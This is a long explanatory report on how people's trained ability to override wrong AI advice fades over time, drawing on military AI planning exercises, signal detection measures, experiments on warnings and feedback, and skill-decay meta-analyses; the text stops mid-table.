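# How fast trained judgment about AI advice fades, and how often to refresh it

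## What is trained, and how its loss is measured

A decision aid is an automated or AI system that gives a person advice, which they may accept or override. People can learn to accept its good advice and override its bad advice. Like most trained skills, this one may fade without practice, so an organisation that depends on it has to decide how often to retrain people. The problem is especially acute for armed forces, because they train people for tasks that may not come up again for months.

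In April 2026, the staff of an infantry brigade in the US Army's 101st Airborne Division used generative AI tools to help write its orders during an exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana. According to *Artificial Staff, Human Command*, an article by three captains for West Point's Modern War Institute (Lajeunesse, Palazini and Tulskie, 2026), a planner talked through a defensive operation for twenty minutes, and half an hour later the staff had a first draft of a complete brigade order. Over the planning cycle, the tools' polished output also included wrong unit designations, inverted phase lines (lines on the map that coordinate movement), control measures with believable names that appeared nowhere in the original order, and travel time estimates that were off by thirty minutes to an hour. The section chiefs caught these errors. The captains credit training and discipline for that, and they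 want the Army's schools to teach how to validate AI output.

That exercise showed the skill when it was freshest. Two of the three captains were due to leave their staff posts that summer to command companies. The exercise doesn't show whether a section chief who makes the same move would still catch an invented control measure six months later, when next checking a machine-drafted order on a different staff and under a deadline.

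Even officers who stay on a staff need the skill only intermittently. According to Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* (2026), the same brigade used AI to draft orders and to process more than 25,000 spot reports in ten days, but did not use it when devising courses of action. War on the Rocks describes operational planning teams as temporary groups formed for a single problem. In its account, use of the AI tool dropped in the later steps of planning.

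### The parts of the skill

Override discrimination is the ability to override an aid's wrong advice while accepting its right advice. It has several parts, as the example of the invented control measure shows. The officer has to know that language models make up names, and has to notice something odd about this one, perhaps that it doesn't match the pattern of the others. The officer then has to look it up in the division's order, which is dull work at an hour when everyone wants the draft finished. After finding that the name is false, the officer has to strike it from a clean-looking document that other people are waiting for.

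The skill has four parts: knowing how the aid fails, noticing signs of an error, checking habitually, and being ready to override the aid. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) make a broader distinction between monitoring a system and intervening in it. They add that a person can intervene only if they understand enough to see that action is needed and have the control to take it.

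The parts probably fade at different rates, though this is an expectation rather than a measured result. Knowledge of failure modes can become outdated as well as fade, since the next version of a tool may fail in new ways. The habit of checking probably depends on whether recent checks found errors, so an officer could stop checking while still remembering every failure mode from the course.

Catching some errors also depends far more on one part of trained judgment than on the others. Small Wars Journal's *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026) reports an experiment at the Army's staff college in which two students with AI agents produced a mission analysis in two hours, against about five for a staff of fourteen. The AI version left out risk assessments because the students' instructions had gaps. A missing section contains no odd name to notice, so an officer finds it through the habit of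 going through a list of what should be there.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Counting the errors that a person catches is a poor way to measure override discrimination, because someone who overrides everything catches every error. Signal detection theory, a method from the psychology of perception, avoids this problem by measuring separately how well a person tells two things apart and how readily the person reports one of them. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the method to people who look for inaccurate and unfair AI outputs.

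Here a hit means overriding wrong advice, and a false alarm means overriding right advice. Let H be the share of wrong advice that a person overrides and F the share of right advice that the person overrides. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.1) is −1.28.

In the model behind the formulas, every piece of advice raises some doubt in the officer's mind. Wrong advice raises more doubt on average, but the bell curves of doubt for right and wrong advice overlap. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the curves' centres in standard deviations. The officer overrides the advice when doubt passes a threshold, and the criterion, c, is the position of that threshold. A c of zero puts the threshold midway between the curves, and a higher c means more reluctance to override.

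In this example, graduates of a course override 80% of wrong advice and 10% of right advice. Six months later, three of them, Adams, Baker and Clark, take a test. In the last column, 90% of the aid's advice is assumed to be right, and accepting right advice or overriding wrong advice counts as correct.

| | Wrong advice overridden (H) | Right advice overridden (F) | d′ | c | Correct responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
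| End of training | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 | 89% |
| Adams, six months later | 60% | 20% | 1.09 | 0.29 | 78% |
| Baker, six months later | 60% | 3% | 2.13 | 0.81 | 93% |
| Clark, six months later | 60% | 7.5% | 1.69 | 0.59 | 89% |

All three now miss 40% of the aid's errors, twice as many as before. Adams has lost much of the ability to tell wrong advice from right, while Baker can still tell them apart as well as before but has become reluctant to override the aid.

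In a refresher, Adams needs practice at telling right advice from wrong, with feedback, whereas a reminder of the consequences of missing an error may be enough for Baker. Suppose an instructor tells both of them to be more sceptical, and both go back to overriding 80% of wrong advice. Baker, with a d′ of 2.13, would also override about 10% of right advice, the same as at the end of training. Adams, with a d′ of 1.09, would override 40% of right advice. In an order with a hundred checkable details, ten of them wrong, Adams would catch eight errors but also reject thirty-six correct details.

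Clark's case shows a limit of the method. Clark checks three out of four details, as well as on the last day of the course, and accepts the rest without reading them. This lapse in habit both lowers d′ and raises c, so Clark looks like a milder case of both Adams's problem and Baker's. Because d′ and c aren't enough to identify the cause, a good test would also record whether the officer opened the source document.

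The last column of the table shows how plain accuracy scores can mislead. Baker now misses twice as many errors, but Baker's score has gone up since training because most advice is right and Baker accepts nearly all of it. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports the same effect in a real experiment, where richer displays of AI advice raised the share of appropriate responses from 61.8% to 66.9%. The gain came from people accepting right advice more often, with no detectable change in how often they corrected wrong advice. Because the AI was right on 75% of trials, accepting more advice was enough to raise the score.

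Counting only the errors caught misleads in the opposite direction. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, pooled ten datasets in which people received AI advice. Where the advice was wrong and contradicted a person's own judgment, people rejected it 80% of the time, exactly the rate of the freshly trained officers above. But where it was right and contradicted them, they adopted it only 34% of the time. Put those rates into the formulas and d′ comes to about 0.43, with c at −0.63. These people were mostly sticking to their first answer. (Berger and colleagues count accepting right advice as the hit. That leaves d′ unchanged and flips the sign of c, so a positive c in their work means a tendency to reject advice.)

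People also catch errors by knowing the job. An officer who has forgotten how the Army names control measures will miss a false one, even if they remember their AI training well. A delayed test therefore needs to measure what the person can do unaided, for example by recording their answer before the advice appears. Otherwise a loss of ordinary staff skills will look like a loss of override discrimination.

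### Decay, and how a test can hide it

Skill decay is the loss of trained performance after a period without practice, and the retention interval is the time between the end of training and the delayed test. Outside a laboratory, people usually get some practice or exposure during that interval. *Examining Operational Skill Decay* (Holt, Schreiber and colleagues, 2011), a study of F-16 pilots, therefore distinguished pure decay, the loss with no practice or exposure at all, from residual decay, the loss that remains when ordinary duties have given some practice.

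Residual decay is the loss a commander faces in practice, but it is harder to generalize from one group to another because it depends on what people did during the interval. Military users of AI differ widely in how much they use it. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reports on use of the Pentagon's generative AI platform, and *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) puts the number of heavy users at roughly a quarter of that. Two officers who finished the same course on the same day could therefore differ by hundreds of hours of AI use when they are tested six months later. Even frequent use may provide little practice in judging AI advice, as when someone accepts a chatbot's summaries every day without checking them. To interpret a study's results, a reader needs to know how much participants used AI during the interval and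 how often they checked its output, as well as how long the interval was.

Relearning, the quick recovery of a decayed skill once practice resumes, can also hide the loss. Say Adams takes a sixty-item test that marks each answer immediately. Adams starts at a d′ of 1.09, relearns from the first few mistakes what a bad draft looks like, and is back to 2.12 by the twentieth item. Averaged over the whole test, the loss appears small. In the field it would be large, because there is no warm-up and the first faulty order after six months is as dangerous as the twentieth. The early trials therefore show how much skill was lost over the interval. Holt and colleagues allowed for this by using the first day of the pilots' return visit to measure decay and the second to measure recovery.

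The early trials also give the noisiest estimates. If a person has seen only ten pieces of wrong advice and overridden eight, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 97%, so a later score of six out of ten doesn't establish that their judgment has faded. More items would narrow the range but also allow more relearning. It is better to test many people briefly, without feedback, and pool their first responses. Testing different people at each interval also helps, because taking a test is itself practice.

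### What a trust questionnaire measures

In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured reliance through behaviour, and concluded that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily reveal whether people rely on AI appropriately. They also found little research on how reliance develops over time. A questionnaire every few months asking people how much they trust the aid would be far cheaper than testing their behaviour, but it could miss a loss of trained judgment.

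The questionnaire cannot measure override discrimination, even in principle, because a trust rating is a single number for the aid as a whole, while override discrimination is a difference between two kinds of case. Whether Adams and Baker gave the same rating or Baker gave a higher one, an instructor could not tell from the ratings that Adams is the one who can no longer recognise an error.

The limited evidence available supports this. In *Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025), 131 people classified images with mock AI advice that got worse for a while and then recovered. Their performance fell while the advice was worse and recovered fully afterwards, but their reported trust fell and stayed low. People who reported more trust gained more from right advice (a correlation of 0.38 with the change in their performance) and lost more from wrong advice (−0.39), as one would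 expect if the rating reflects how heavily someone relies on the aid in general. A questionnaire might therefore, at best, detect something like a shift in c. In the same experiments, telling people to stay sceptical reduced overreliance (accepting wrong advice) slightly at most, and increased underreliance (rejecting right advice).

### The three questions

The half-loss time, the time it takes to lose half of what training gained, is a useful summary of how fast the skill fades. Calculating it requires a score from before the course as well as after. In Adams's study, scores fell from 2.12 to 1.09. That is about half the gain if untrained officers score zero, but about two thirds if they score 0.6.

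Several features of the skill might predict its loss, including how much of it is fact and how much is habit, how thoroughly people first learned it, and how often they need it at work.

How should a unit space its refreshers? A refresher is any later practice, test or reminder meant to restore or keep the skill, and spacing means spreading practice over separate sessions instead of doing it all in one. The choice depends on the answers to the other two questions and on how many missed errors the unit can tolerate before the next session.

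## Experiments that train people to judge automated and AI advice

The most direct way to measure how long people retain the ability to tell which advice to override would be to train them in it, leave them without practice for some months, and then give them a mix of right and wrong advice. A brief search found no experiment that did this, even with a delay of only one week. The search did not cover research on drivers or soldiers, and it missed some of the later work with the spacecraft simulator described below, so such experiments may exist.

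Many experiments have tested whether people can learn to judge automated and AI advice at all. Their results matter for deciding how often to refresh training because people can only lose a skill they have learned, and some popular kinds of training seem to teach very little.

### Letting trainees see the aid fail

Automation researchers disagree about whether training helps. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of the field, concludes that automation bias (the errors people make by relying on an imperfect aid) affects novices and experts alike and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". But *Check the box!*, a study of AI in personnel selection, cites a flight-simulator experiment in which participants who were told about automation bias and encouraged to verify the system did better than a control group. Both can be true if training reduces the bias without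 removing it, which is roughly what happened in Berlin.

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) trained 24 engineering students to run a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. A user makes an omission error by missing a fault when the aid raises no alarm, and a commission error by ordering the wrong repair after the aid misdiagnoses a fault.

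The students spent four hours learning to find and manage faults by hand. On another day they trained with the aid, and the experimenters warned all of them that it could fail. The aid missed two of the ten training faults for half the students, and the experimenter gave them feedback on which faults they had detected. It worked perfectly for the other half. Everyone then ran the system for 100 minutes, during which the aid handled nine faults correctly and missed the tenth.

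Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% failed to notice that tenth fault, compared with 18% (two out of eleven) of those who had seen the aid fail in training. The effect is very large, but the sample is tiny. The difference between the groups didn't last long, because the warned students learned about as much from that one real miss as the others had from the training. When the aid missed another fault shortly afterwards, only 22% of the warned students overlooked it.

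The training did not reduce commission errors. At the last fault the aid gave a false diagnosis, and 74% of the students ordered the wrong repair, with almost no difference between the groups. Most of them hadn't checked every reading needed to prove the aid wrong, but a fifth had and followed it anyway. The students who caught the false diagnosis had checked 89% of the relevant readings during the earlier faults, compared with 49% for those who missed it.

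Bahner and colleagues also summarise an earlier experiment from their laboratory that reversed this arrangement, with the aid giving false diagnoses during training. Trainees afterwards checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, but they didn't monitor the system any more closely when the aid was silent. So people learn to distrust the particular function that they have seen fail. A staff course that used only invented control measures as examples, which are like false diagnoses, would probably not teach an officer to look for a missing risk assessment, which is like an alarm that fails to sound. The course and any later test would need examples of both.

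In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long people worked with an aid before it failed, and whether the failure was their first or second. Failures affected people more strongly than spells of reliable operation did, so a few staged failures in a short course may have more effect than hours of smooth running. It is unclear whether they would still have more effect after several months of smooth running. The experiment by Bahner and colleagues did not test this, because the training and the test took place in the same four-hour session.

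### Learning an AI's reliability from feedback

People can also work out an AI's weaknesses from its track record, provided they find out each time whether it was right. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) gave 200 online participants fifty trials each. On each trial, the participant watched a one-second animation of coloured dots, saw which colour the AI thought was more numerous and how confident it was, judged whether the AI was correct, and immediately saw the answer. The colours were always equal in number, so participants could succeed only by learning how the AI's stated confidence related to its accuracy. The AI was right half the time.

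In the standard condition, where high confidence meant the AI was probably right, accuracy rose from 62% in the first ten trials to 86% in the last ten. Participants did about as well with an overconfident AI (55% to 87%) and an underconfident one (62% to 88%). When Li and Steyvers reversed the scale, so that high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong, accuracy rose from 42% to only 69%.

If we count a judgment that the AI is wrong as an override, we can convert the group averages in the standard condition into d′ and c. At the start, participants overrode 52% of wrong advice and 28% of right advice, which gives a d′ of 0.63. By the end they overrode 82% and 10%, for a d′ of 2.20. They had become much better at telling wrong advice from right, not just more suspicious, since the criterion changed little, from 0.27 to 0.18. The median participant finished the whole experiment in about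 nine minutes.

With the reversed scale, d′ went from −0.44 to about 1.00, and the average conceals a split. In the last twenty trials, 44% of the participants in that condition failed to get above 60% correct, compared with fewer than 15% in the other conditions. Li and Steyvers explain the difference with a simple model of learning. Let r be the confidence that the AI reports and v the participant's belief that the AI is right. Then

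log-odds(v) = b + w × log-odds(r)

where b is the participant's general trust in the AI and w is the weight they give to its stated confidence. After each answer, with g equal to 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong,

b changes by α × (g − v)

w changes by α′ × (g − v) × log-odds(r)

where α and α′ are learning rates, which vary from person to person and depend on whether the AI was right.

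On average, participants began with b at 0.60 and w at 0.69. If the AI reported 90% confidence, a person with these values would estimate about an 89% chance that it was right. If it then turned out to be wrong, both b and w would fall sharply. An error at 50% confidence would reduce b but leave w unchanged, because the log-odds of 50% is zero. Among people who mastered the reversed scale, w fell to about −2.15. For the others, it fell to roughly zero and stayed there, which amounts to ignoring the AI's confidence.

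This suggests a guess that, without practice, people drift back toward what they believed before training. Someone who had learned the standard scale would return to a belief that works fairly well, while someone who had learned the reversed scale would return to one that does worse than chance. If so, lessons that contradict intuition need refreshing soonest. For users of language models, the obvious example is that fluent, well-formatted text can be false. But nobody has tested whether people's reliance on AI drifts this way.

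All of this learning depends on feedback. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked students thirty questions about science, logic and probability, then had them discuss five of them with an advisor. In the first experiment, with 123 students, the advisor was a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. After each conversation, the student learned the correct answer.

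In the fifth conversation the model always argued against the student's own answer. It persuaded 95% of the students for whom it had always been right, and 61% of those for whom it had always been wrong. The second group had learned something, but most of them still followed an advisor that had been wrong in all four earlier conversations. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated how often it said incorrect things at 5.6 on average, so knowing that an aid is unreliable evidently isn't enough to make people override it.

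Part of the explanation is that Jones and colleagues picked the fifth question from those the student had been least sure about. In the fourth conversation, about a question the student had answered very confidently, the always-wrong model persuaded only 35% of the students who disagreed with it. People seem to apply what they know about an aid's record mainly when they also know something about the subject.

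The second experiment repeated the procedure with 128 students but gave them no feedback, and the model's record did not affect how persuasive it was. Across all four experiments, Jones and colleagues report that people with feedback trusted helpful models 67% of the time and unhelpful ones 21% of the time. Without feedback, the helpful model persuaded people 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48%. A staff officer who accepts a wrong travel time from a machine-drafted order may never hear that it was wrong, and so is closer to the students without feedback. Courses therefore have to give officers the right answers, which they often won't get on the job. That would fit the proposal in *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) that people learn to judge claims mainly from the checks they make themselves.

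What people learn about an AI's reliability can become outdated even if they remember it well. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 100 people chose chess moves over thirty trials with an AI's help. For one group, the AI's advice dropped from 80% right to 20% right after the twentieth trial. The share of good final moves fell from 70% to 21% over the next five trials, and recovered only to 33% in the last five. The players' own first choices, made before they saw the advice, showed no comparable drop. They hadn't forgotten what they had learned, but were still treating the AI as they had before it changed, as an officer might after a software update.

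### Warnings, tutorials and lessons in self-knowledge

Practice with feedback takes time to prepare and requires someone who knows the right answers. Telling people to be careful would be much easier.

The evidence is mixed on whether telling people to be wary of advice helps them judge it. Peters and Scharlau ran four experiments in which people sorted abstract figures by unknown rules or judged whether images were real or fake. Instructing people to stay sceptical and review every piece of advice made their performance worse. Vicente and Matute (2026) had better results in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*. Their participants classified tissue samples for a fictitious disease, 60 with help from an AI that made systematic errors and then 25 without help. In the first experiment, with 175 people, some participants read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time and others that it was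 right 80% of the time. Although the information was identical, those who read about errors followed fewer bad suggestions and carried less of the AI's bias into the cases they judged alone.

In the second experiment, with 198 people, a general warning about AI errors and biases also reduced the bias people picked up. The third experiment, with 243 people, included a group that had no AI. People who had the AI and the warning still made more errors than that group.

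A warning helped with the tissue samples and an instruction to be sceptical did harm with the images, most likely because the tissue samples are easier to check. Anyone who looks again at a tissue sample can judge whether dark or light cells predominate. Someone who looks again at a realistic fake face may still be unable to tell that it is fake, and can then only reject advice at random. In the terms used earlier, a warning can lower c, but it raises d′ only if it gets people to use evidence that they already know how to read. Checking a unit designation against the division's order resembles the tissue task, while judging whether a machine-written course of action is sound is more like judging the fake face.

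Teaching people about their own limits doesn't seem to be a substitute either. Liu also reanalysed data from 249 people who had solved logical reasoning problems with AI advice in two batches, some of whom had a tutorial. Among tutorial participants who had misjudged their own performance, the average self-assessment error fell from 1.67 to 1.14, but their final answers were no better than before when the AI's advice was misleading. Liu estimates the tutorial's effect as a loss of 1.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 8.9 to a gain of 6.0, which rules out a large benefit but not a small one.

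*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) reports a similar result from an experiment that trained people's own probability judgments. Three hundred novices estimated the chance that images of white blood cells were cancerous, first with feedback, then with an AI's predictions shown after each judgment, and finally alone. The AI was 94% accurate, but its original probabilities were more cautious than that accuracy warranted. One group saw those probabilities, another saw probabilities corrected to match the AI's accuracy, and a third saw only the AI's classification of each image.

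Only the cautious probabilities improved people's calibration, which is how closely their confidence matched how often they were right. On the standard measure, where zero is perfect, their error fell from 0.063 to 0.041. They gave fewer extreme answers but became no better than the other groups at telling cancerous cells from healthy ones. An officer who has learned to feel less certain may look things up more often, which would be useful. The experiment didn't test this, because participants received no advice in the final phase.

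The cleanest comparison between warning people about failures and showing them failures is still the one by Bahner and colleagues, because both of their groups received the warning and only one saw the failures. The group that saw them did much better on the errors that the training covered. For a unit worried about forgetting, a warning does have the advantage of being very easy to repeat.

### Tests after two days, four weeks and eight months

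Among the experiments that taught people how to handle an AI's answers, the longest delay between training and testing was two days. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) describes a school workshop on the critical use of language models, followed two days later by a science task. Students who had attended the workshop managed their use of the model better than those who hadn't. All the students came from one school, and the researchers didn't assign them to the workshop individually at random. The researchers call for tests of retention.

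Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, recruited 105 adults online for a four-week study. After 28 dropped out and ten were excluded for failing attention checks, 67 remained. Participants completed a session in weeks 0, 2 and 4. In each session, they first judged on their own four news items, each a headline with a picture. Two were real and two were AI-generated fakes. They then discussed the same items for up to nine rounds with a chatbot that could search the web and argued for the correct answer. Finally, they judged some new items on their own, so each session produced an unaided score from before the conversation and another from after it.

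With the chatbot's help, accuracy was about 21 percentage points higher. But unaided accuracy after the conversation was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0. Nearly all of that fall came from people mistaking fake news for real, while their accuracy on real items held steady. Unaided accuracy before the conversation fell by 6.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 15.3 to a rise of 1.7, so that change could be due to chance.

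The score from before the conversation is the better guide to what people retained, because they hadn't used the chatbot for two weeks. The score from after it also reflects how tired they were, and perhaps a reluctance to think hard right after relying on the chatbot. Rani and colleagues suggest both explanations. In the study, repeated conversations with an accurate and persuasive chatbot produced no visible improvement in people's own ability to spot fakes.

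Rani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no group judging the same kind of news without AI, so their study can't show that the chatbot made people worse. People may simply try less hard the third time they do a forty-minute online task. For the same reason, the study can't quite establish that the chatbot failed to help. If boredom alone would have lowered scores by fifteen points, a drop of seven would mean the chatbot had helped.

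The study also doesn't test how trained reliance decays, because the researchers removed the six items that the chatbot got wrong before the study began. The chatbot was therefore right on every remaining item, and participants had no reason to practise overriding it. If anything, they practised agreeing with it. By a count of keywords, expressions of agreement with the chatbot rose from 20.9% in week 0 to 28.5% in week 4. About a quarter of the participants also went from doubting the AI to saying that it had taught them to spot false news, which is a reason for caution when judging a course's effects by asking the people who took it.

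The only retest after many months comes from the older automation research, and it used an earlier version of the Berlin group's spacecraft simulator. Sauer, Hockey and Wastell (2000), in *Effects of training on short- and long-term skill retention*, gave 25 people at a British university about six hours of training in managing the life-support system. In this version, automatic controllers kept the cabin safe until something broke. The operator then had to notice the problem, diagnose it without a diagnostic aid, and take over. Thirteen trainees learned set procedures for each fault, while the other twelve learned how the parts of the system affected one another. All 25 took a one-hour test, and 17 took it again eight months later with no practice in between.

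They had kept most of what they had learned. The share of faults that people misdiagnosed at the first attempt rose from 13.1% to 18.2%, but the rise was not statistically significant. Diagnosis took longer, 122 seconds on average instead of 101, but the cabin's readings spent less time in the danger zone, 3.0% instead of 5.2%. That time roughly doubled for the faults people had practised, from 0.4% to 0.9%, but halved for the hardest faults, which they had never practised.

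Eight months without practice is unlikely to have made people better at the hardest part of the job. Sauer and colleagues think the first test was partly responsible for the apparent improvement. They questioned participants about the hardest faults after that test, which may have prompted them to think about those faults and made them more confident of coping. They also found signs that people concentrated more on the main task at the retest and less on secondary ones. The retest conditions helped too, because participants began with a three-minute warm-up and a reminder of every task, and could consult a fault-finding guide. With 17 participants, the statistical tests had at best about an even chance of detecting a real effect, so a non-significant result is weak evidence that there was no effect.

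Someone who can still diagnose a leaking valve after eight months knows enough to catch an aid that blames the wrong valve. But some people might not use that knowledge, like the students who read every relevant gauge and still followed a false diagnosis. The experiment is encouraging about how well people retain knowledge of the system, but it gives no evidence about whether they keep checking AI advice or stay ready to override it.

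### Why a test at the end of training can't predict retention

The table shows when each experiment's last test took place and what that test measured. The two experiments with long delays did not measure how people respond to wrong advice.

| Experiment | Training | Last test | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bahner and colleagues | Staged failures of a diagnostic aid | Same session | Noticing missed alarms, rejecting a false diagnosis |
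| Li and Steyvers | Feedback on an AI's answers | Last 10 of 50 trials | Telling right advice from wrong |
| Jones and colleagues, first experiment | Feedback after four conversations | Fifth conversation | Resisting or accepting an argument |
| Peters and Scharlau | Instruction to stay sceptical | During the task that followed | Accepting and rejecting advice |
| Vicente and Matute | Warning about AI errors | Next phase of the task | Unaided judgment after biased advice |
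| Liu, tutorial data | Tutorial | Next batch of problems | Answers under misleading advice |
| *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* | Exposure to an AI's probabilities | Next phase of the task | Unaided probability judgments |
| *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* | School workshop | Two days later | Managing the use of a language model |
| Rani and colleagues | Conversations with an accurate chatbot | Four weeks after the first session | Unaided judgment of news |
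| Sauer and colleagues | Managing faults in a simulator | Eight months later | Fault management without advice |

The training with the best results on the day does not always have the best results later. At the end of training in the spacecraft experiment, people who had learned procedures identified faults in 92 seconds on average, while people who had learned how the system worked took 109. Eight months later, the procedure group took 131 seconds and the system group took 113. Sauer and colleagues suggest that people forget procedures more readily than an understanding of the system, which lets them work out what to do. This is one measure out of many in a small sample, so it doesn't prove that teaching how the system works is better.

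A test at the end of a course measures how well people judge advice at that point, but not how quickly they will lose the skill. Suppose one course brings people to a d′ of 2.1, with a half-loss time of two months, and another brings them to only 1.6, with a half-loss time of a year. If untrained people score zero and each skill keeps halving at its own rate, then after six months the first group would score about 0.26 and the second about 1.13.

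Theory can't yet predict how fast trained judgment fades. The model that Li and Steyvers fitted to their participants was designed to reproduce people's decisions during learning, and it reproduces 75% of them, but it has no term for forgetting. Because b and w change only when an answer arrives, the model predicts that someone who returns after six months away will have exactly the judgment they left with.

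People tested immediately after training also have an unusual advantage. They read the warning a few minutes ago or have just watched the aid fail, and they probably expect it to fail again. The Berlin students who had only heard a warning caught up with the others after a single missed alarm, so performance on the day depends heavily on what happened in the last hour. Months later, people's most recent experience will quite possibly be of an aid that seemed to work.

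To measure a half-loss time, an experiment would need a later test, an untrained comparison group, which Rani and colleagues lacked, and a mix of right and wrong advice, which Sauer and colleagues had no reason to include. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), a protocol for experiments on how people check claims with and without AI, notes that a test after one week does not establish effects over months. It also recommends randomly assigning people to take or skip any intermediate test, so that researchers can measure how much the test itself taught. None of this is technically difficult. The main obstacles are the long wait and the need to recruit enough people at the start to allow for dropout, which was more than a quarter in the four-week study and about a third in the eight-month study.

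## Meta-analyses of skill loss without practice

None of those experiments gives a half-loss time for override discrimination. There is far more evidence about other skills. Three meta-analyses have pooled hundreds of studies in which people learned a task, went without practice for a while and were tested again. The latest gives a half-loss time of about 6.5 months, a figure that planners could easily use in a training plan.

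Researchers score performance in seconds, errors, points and so on, so a meta-analyst first has to convert every result to a common unit, the standardized mean difference:

standardized mean difference = (average at the delayed test − average at the end of training) / standard deviation of people's scores

A negative value is a loss. At −1, a person who was average at the end of training has dropped to about the 16th percentile of the freshly trained group. This unit differs from that of d′ because the standard deviation here describes how much people differ from one another, while the one in d′ describes the spread of a single person's doubts. Suppose the graduates of a course have an average d′ of 2.12. A standardized loss of 1 lowers that average to 1.62 if the standard deviation between graduates is 0.5, and to 1.12 if it is 1.0, which is roughly where Adams ended up.

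### The 1998 analysis of all kinds of skill

Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, collected 189 data points from 53 articles, grouped them by time without practice and averaged each group. Their best-known result is that average skill loss grows from 0.01 standard deviations immediately after training to 1.40 after more than a year.

The averages between those two figures don't show a steady decline. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) reprints these averages for a set of 178 data points, in which the loss after a year is 1.27. Tatel also applied the 1998 method to studies from the same period that tested motor skills, those with a substantial physical component. The table compares the two sets of averages, with the number of data points in brackets. The motor skills column covers only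 studies that scored accuracy.

| Time without practice | All skills (Arthur and colleagues) | Motor skills (Tatel) |
|---|---|---|
| Up to a week | −1.01 (89) | −0.13 (91) |
| 8 to 14 days | −1.52 (13) | −0.75 (9) |
| 15 to 28 days | −0.93 (19) | −0.66 (14) |
| 29 to 90 days | −0.65 (33) | −0.71 (67) |
| 91 to 180 days | −1.39 (7) | −0.18 (2) |
| 181 to 365 days | −1.03 (11) | −1.12 (6) |
| More than a year | −1.27 (3) | −2.51 (7) |

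(The first row for all skills leaves out three data points from gaps of less than a day, which showed no loss.)

In the 1998 data, people seem to lose more skill after two weeks without practice than after two months. This is probably because each row contains different tasks, so the averages reflect the mix of tasks as well as the passage of time. Some rows also have very few data points. About half of all the data points came from gaps in practice of a week or less, and only 2% from gaps of more than a year.

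The first row matters most for judging AI advice. Across all skills, people lost one standard deviation within a week, but they lost almost nothing in motor skills. Tatel thinks this is largely because the 1998 collection included tasks such as memorising nonsense syllables, which people forget very fast.

Arthur and colleagues also compared types of task directly. The average loss was 1.15 on cognitive tasks, which call for perception, problem-solving or decisions, and 0.75 on physical ones. It was 1.02 when researchers scored accuracy and 0.33 when they scored speed. Losses were similar on artificial laboratory tasks (0.98) and natural ones (0.93). People lost less when they only had to recognise the right answer, and when test conditions resembled those of training.

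### Training for work

Wang (2010), in *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, kept only studies relevant to organisations, because research on nonsense syllables is a poor guide to job training. This left 111 effects from 35 manuscripts, and only eight articles also appear in the 1998 analysis. The average loss was 0.38, compared with 0.95 in the 1998 analysis. It was 0.08 within a day and 0.71 at 90 to 180 days, the longest gap in the collection, but it did not rise steadily in between.

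Wang rated the cognitive and physical demands of each task. People lost most on tasks with moderate cognitive and minimal physical demands, and least on tasks with strong physical and minimal cognitive demands. Reading a machine-drafted order for errors makes minimal physical demands, but its cognitive demands could be moderate or high. High demands would suggest a smaller loss, because the tasks that Wang rated as high in cognitive and low in physical demands showed a loss of only 0.35, about the average for the whole collection.

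Another distinction is between closed-loop and open-loop tasks. In this literature, a closed-loop task has a clear beginning and end and a fixed sequence of steps, like taking apart a rifle. An open-loop task is continuous and requires constant adjustment, like keeping a sight on a moving target. (Control engineers use the terms almost the other way round.) For an officer, comparing an order with its source document line by line is close to a closed-loop task, while watching a stream of AI alerts for a whole shift is closer to an open-loop task.

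Wang found larger losses on closed-loop tasks (0.44) than on open-loop tasks (0.30), which agrees with most earlier reviews. Arthur and colleagues had found smaller losses on closed-loop tasks (0.71) than on open-loop tasks (1.04). They suspected this was an accident of their sample, because nearly all of their open-loop tasks were also cognitive. They may well be right, but it shows how easily the effects of two task features can be confused when comparing different studies.

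Task complexity doesn't consistently predict skill loss either. In the studies Wang collected, people lost 0.50 on tasks with few distinct steps and 0.26 on tasks with many, perhaps because a complicated task takes more thought to learn. But they lost more on tasks that required closer coordination of the steps.

### How the 2025 analysis arrives at 6.5 months

*Procedural skill retention and decay* (Tatel and Ackerman, 2025) is the final version of Tatel's analysis, with 1,344 effects from 457 reports. It covers only motor skills, including surgery, resuscitation, flying, marksmanship, golf and many laboratory tasks. Tatel and Ackerman fitted a straight line to the size of the loss against the number of months without practice, instead of grouping studies by length of gap. They fitted separate lines for measures of accuracy, speed, and a mix of the two.

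To calculate the half-loss times, they also estimated the average gain from training. The first three columns below come from Tatel's dissertation, which used nearly the same data, and the half-loss times come from the published article.

| Measure | Loss at month zero | Further loss per month | Gain from training | Half-loss time |
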